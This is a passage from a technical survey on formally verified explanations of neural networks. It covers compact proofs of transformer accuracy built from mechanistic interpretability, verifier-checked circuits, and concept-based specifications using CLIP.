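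Lowering x1 far enough changes the label, so x1 is relevant even though the explanation is empty. The proof covers only changes up to the chosen limit, although De Palma and colleagues describe the freed features as ones that "do not affect the classification outcome". In FAME's ResNet experiment, the limit was less than 1% of the brightness range, so changing a freed pixel from black to white could still change the prediction.

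More robust networks make this problem worse. If a verifier can prove that no permitted change affects the label, the explanation is empty, so certified training leaves less to explain at the distance it was designed for. De Palma and colleagues used CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes of 2/255, but explained them at 8/255 and 16/255. Explanations at larger distances are more informative but harder to verify. Allowing every pixel to take any value would remove the dependence on a chosen distance, but most of the images the proof had to cover would be meaningless noise.

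A verified explanation can reveal a fault in the classifier. If keeping only the sky pixels around a traffic sign fixed guaranteed the label, even if the sign's own pixels changed considerably, a developer would have good reason to distrust the classifier. An explanation that covers three quarters of the image is much less likely to reveal such a fault.

### The effect of a false proof

If a verifier wrongly reports that a feature can vary without changing the prediction, the program frees it when it should have kept it fixed. This makes the explanation smaller, so the error looks like an improvement by the usual measure. Later steps can't correct the error because they only free more features, so the counterexample that the verifier missed remains possible.

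The same reasoning makes the result fairly easy to check. The last query answered "proven" covers all the freed features together. If that answer is correct, the explanation is sufficient, regardless of the earlier answers. A user could check that one query, rather than hundreds, with a second verifier or a proof certificate. To confirm that a held feature is necessary, the user only needs to run the network on its counterexample.

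The false proofs that Zhou and colleagues found involved average pooling and other less common operations, while most of the networks in these studies use ordinary ReLU layers. There is no particular reason to think the published explanations are wrong, but they are subject to the same qualifications as other proofs. For example, the deployed program may round differently from the function the verifier analysed.

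### Scale and the missing evidence from users

Certified explanations are still limited by the size of network the verifier can handle, as both papers by Bassan and colleagues acknowledge. De Palma and colleagues write that even their largest networks are small compared with those used in many real applications. They tested only feedforward ReLU networks and expect that working with language data would require substantial changes.

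The deletion algorithm can fail unnoticed on a network that is too large. If the verifier can't settle most queries, the algorithm holds most of the pixels fixed. The resulting explanation is still correct, since holding the entire image fixed always guarantees the label, but it's useless. Reports that a method scales to a larger network therefore need to include the size of its explanations as well as the running time.

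Researchers generally assume that smaller explanations are better for users. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that size is the only measure needed to compare verified explanations, because the verifier already ensures they are sufficient. Accordingly, the main experiments on FAVEX, FAME, neuron merging and additive models measured size, time and sometimes sufficiency, but none involved people using the explanations.

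Experiments with people could test that assumption. A sufficient explanation doesn't show what happens when its own features change, so a fair test would ask people which changes leave the label the same. Researchers could give one group verified explanations and another group unverified ones of similar size, then compare how often each group wrongly said that a change would leave the label the same.

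## Using explanations to build proofs and specifications

Explanations can also help with proofs. The verifiers described so far calculate bounds from a network's weights without using any explanation of what its parts do. A researcher who knows how the network reaches its answers may be able to skip cases that make no difference. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on networks that pick out the largest of several numbers.

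### A network that finds the largest number

The main experiments used small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head, no ReLUs and about 8,300 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

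The aim was to prove a lower bound on this accuracy. Such a proof covers every input, unlike a proof of local robustness. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, which gives the exact accuracy. But each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of cases by 64, so this was feasible only for sequences of up to four numbers.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the networks operate. The attention head gives each number in the sequence a weight that depends almost entirely on the number's size and very little on its position. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. For the sequence 12, 3, 11, 10, the weights are about 73% for 12, 21% for 11, 6% for 10 and almost nothing for 3. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights,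 so 12 gets the highest score.

### Trading length for accuracy

The first shortcut relies on the head computing a weighted average. For the sequence 50, 20, 30, 10, the proof checks only simpler sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. The number of combinations to check is then on the order of 64³ rather than 64⁴.

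Even shorter proofs assume that every number well below the maximum is as harmful as the worst of them, which weakens the bound only slightly because small numbers get little weight. These proofs also bound parts of the network separately and add up the worst cases. Like interval arithmetic, this can lose information about how the parts are related.

Knowing what each part depends on can restore some of these connections. Suppose one part contributes 10·y and another contributes −10·y + z, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The total is z, which is at least 0, but adding the parts' separate minimums, 0 and −10, gives a lower bound of −10. A researcher who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can move its average over z, −10·y + 0.5, into the first part. The first part is then always 0.5, what remains of the second is at least −0.5, and the bound becomes 0, the true minimum.

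The table shows six of the 102 proof strategies, with averages over the 151 networks. The researchers rounded the numbers of operations to powers of two.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and bound parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
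| Also treat attention as depending only on a number's size | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the resulting error | 4 million | 28.4% |

The first shortcut reduced the computation by a factor of about four million and lowered the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. The next reduced the computation by only another factor of 16 and lowered the bound by 25 points. The networks' true accuracy is the same in every row, so a bound of 70% means that the proof cannot rule out failure on the other 30% of inputs, not that the networks fail on them.

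### Why a tight bound supports an explanation

A compact proof uses an explanation to simplify the network, then assumes that everything left out hurts performance as much as possible. The resulting bound holds even if the explanation is wrong. If the explanation misses something important, the part left out is large and the bound is loose. A short proof with a tight bound is therefore evidence that the explanation captures most of what the network does. The proof has to be short because running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation.

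Gross and colleagues tested this by comparing networks. Attention depended more exclusively on a number's size in some networks than in others, which made the explanation more faithful to those networks. Proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds for them. But even for the type of proof where this relationship was clearest, this difference in attention accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

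The bound also depends on the proof writer's skill. The averaging trick doubled the proven accuracy for the same networks with about the same number of operations. So a poor bound may come from a clumsy proof rather than a bad explanation.

### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small unexplained errors as the main obstacle. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, and replacing the product with a simpler matrix caused only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. This worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

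Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each either −0.01 or 0.01, and the correct answer leads by 0.5. If all 100 terms favour the wrong answer, they add up to 1 and reverse the result. If their signs are independent and random, the total stays within 0.2 of zero about 95% of the time and almost never reaches 0.5. A proof has to allow for the first case unless someone can rule it out. More layers make the problem worse, since ten layers that could each double an error could together multiply it by 1,024.

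Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees, which estimate what typically happens, and cite a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. As its title suggests, the idea is to treat quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. In the example, the lead of 0.5 would count as safe under such an estimate.

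This is a weaker guarantee than a proof, because training might have aligned the errors, and an attacker can search for an input that aligns them. Unlike the sampling guarantees described earlier, a heuristic guarantee depends on an unproven assumption about the network. But an estimate calculated from the weights might reveal a one-in-a-million failure that a sample of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly miss.

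### Clock arithmetic and shuffles

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to networks with ReLUs. These networks add numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds up the rectangles to approximate the area.

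This let them prove limits on the layer's error without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. In their main network, the approximation's actual error was 3% to 5%, while the proven limits were 48% to 70%. The limits were this loose largely because the proof could not account for errors that cancel, for example when rectangles cover one stretch of the curve too densely and the next too thinly. The limits also cover only this step, so they do not prove that the network's answers are correct.

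Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks receive two ways of shuffling five objects and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in turn. There are 120 shuffles and therefore 14,400 pairs. This is the task on which Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had reached contradictory explanations. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed, and tested their own explanation as follows:

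1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads in the idealized network.
3. Calculate how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

In the idealized network, the lead is the same for every pair, so one run is enough for step 2. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair. The proven lower bound on accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks tested and zero for about half. Many of the failures were networks that did not fit the explanation, for example because they lacked neurons that it required. Among the 55 networks without such deviations, the average bound was 91.7%.

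Wu and colleagues' proof based on the explanation by Stander and colleagues gave a bound of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation, because the explanation describes individual neurons correctly and their proof may have been too pessimistic about the rest. Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation by changing parts of a network and observing the effect on its output, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same tests on a network to which the explanation cannot apply. A tight bound is therefore stronger support for an explanation than success on those tests, though a different explanation could support an equally good proof.

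Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four approaches to mechanistic interpretability, including sparse autoencoders, and consider compact proofs promising because they take many qualities of a good explanation into account. (Jaburi also worked on the study of shuffles.)

### Circuits checked by a verifier

A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour by itself. Researchers usually look for one by switching off components and checking on sample inputs that the output stays about the same. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace these sample checks with a verifier. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs, and the verifier tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a fixed amount for every input in a region.

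The search works like the deletion algorithm, but with components of the network instead of input features. The components are neurons for MNIST, and for the other datasets they are filters, which detect patterns in an image. The table compares circuits found using samples with circuits found using the verifier α,β-CROWN. "Holds throughout" is the share of sample-based circuits that stay within the limit over the whole region.

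| Images | Sample-based: components | Holds throughout | Proven: components | Proven: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits hold throughout by construction and are only slightly larger than the sample-based circuits, so most of the sample-based circuits were missing just a few components. But finding a sample-based circuit took less than a second.

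These circuits replace the output of every removed component with zero. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and a circuit may work only because of it. Hadad and colleagues therefore also searched for circuits that keep working when the removed components take any values they could have on inputs in the region. For CIFAR-10, each search took about 90 minutes, and the circuits had about 66 filters.

An algorithm that removes components one at a time can leave unnecessary ones behind. Suppose three components contribute y, z and −z to the output. Removing only z or only −z changes the total, so the algorithm keeps both, even though removing them together would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the permitted values, the algorithm leaves no unnecessary components if the circuit has to meet both requirements at once. In the example, z and −z would then both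 be necessary, because their replacement values might not cancel.

A proven circuit identifies components that are sufficient, such as a set of 19 filters, but does not explain what they compute. It could still make later proofs easier. If every score in the circuit is within δ of the network's, and the circuit's top score exceeds the others by more than 2δ, then the network must give the same label. A researcher could check many properties on the smaller circuit this way, but would first have to run the verifier on the full network to establish δ.

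Hadad and colleagues describe their work as the first to use neural network verification to find circuits. They chose networks from earlier verification studies, including a ResNet (a common type of image classifier) for CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

### Specifications in words

Explanations can also help people write specifications. Nobody has a formula for images that show a pedestrian or a truck, and *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes an urgent need for more expressive specification languages. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing specifications with concepts that another network has learned. One example requires that whenever a classifier answers "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in the image than "ears".

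They get the concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns both images and text into lists of 512 numbers, and an image and a caption that fit together get similar lists. The method has four steps:

1. Give CLIP several captions for a concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average the resulting lists to get a direction for the concept.
2. Fit a linear map from the classifier's internal representation of an image to CLIP's representation of the same image.
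3. Measure how strongly a concept is present by how closely the mapped representation points in the concept's direction.
4. Use a solver to search a region of internal representations for one that the classifier labels "truck" but in which "ears" is stronger than "wheels".

Whether the specification holds depends on the region being checked. In a simplified case, let w and e be the strengths of "wheels" and "ears", and suppose the classifier answers "truck" when 2·w − e is more than 1. If both strengths lie between 0 and 1, every input classified as "truck" has stronger wheels than ears, because w must be more than (1 + e)/2, which is at least e. If the strengths can go up to 3, the specification fails at w = 2.1 and e = 3, where the classifier answers "truck" even though ears are stronger.

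Mangal and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes with 96.7% accuracy. They first used a region that included the representations of all images the network labelled "truck". Each of the 512 numbers in a representation could vary independently between its lowest and highest value across those images. The solver found violations, but many combinations of numbers in such a region probably do not correspond to any image. Smaller regions produced fewer or milder violations. Some regions with no violations of any specification contained only a single representation, so those proofs covered little more than a known image.

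The solver took no more than a few seconds because it analysed only the network's last layer, which has 5,130 of its roughly 11 million parameters. Mangal and colleagues write that their results show proofs are possible "even for very large models such as ResNet or CLIP", but this overstates what they verified. The proof does not cover how the other layers turn pixels into a representation. A small change to the pixels could move the representation out of the region where the proof applies.

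A more basic objection is that CLIP is itself an unverified network. If it responds to roads when given the word "wheels", a proof that "truck" implies "wheels" shows only that "truck" implies something CLIP associates with wheels. The linear map adds more error because it reproduces only about 79% of the variation in CLIP's representations.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to this interpretation of the concepts. They checked the interpretation on test images, for example by measuring how often images of trucks scored higher for wheels than for ears. The results were good for most concepts but poor for "text" on trucks. They recommend using only concepts that CLIP represents well, and expect larger models to represent more concepts well. This advice is reasonable for ordinary photographs, but a check on test images can't show that the concepts keep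 their meaning throughout a region, as the proof requires.

The same concepts may be more useful without a proof. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses them to analyze a network statistically, locate faults and monitor the network while it runs. A monitor could flag an image classified as a truck if the concept "ears" is stronger than "wheels". It would examine only the images the network receives, so it would not need a definition of all realistic images. It would still miss errors that CLIP shares with the classifier.

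### The distance to models in use

A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 840,000 times as large as the networks that find the largest number. Research on verifiers that do not rely on explanations also uses small transformers. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which speeds up branch and bound, reports results for a small transformer from the verification competition.

Toy models differ from chatbots in their tasks as well as their size. On the toy tasks, a program can calculate the right answer for every input, so accuracy has an exact meaning. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can calculate, so a compact proof would first need a specification of what counts as a good reply.

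The toy tasks also have so few inputs that a computer can check them all, so nobody needs the shorter proof. A compact proof would be valuable for a language model, because there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 and no computer could try them all. But that proof would require an explanation of nearly everything the model does with those words. If sparse autoencoders captured 85% of the variation in each layer's activations, the proof would need a worst-case bound on the effect of the remaining 15% at every layer.
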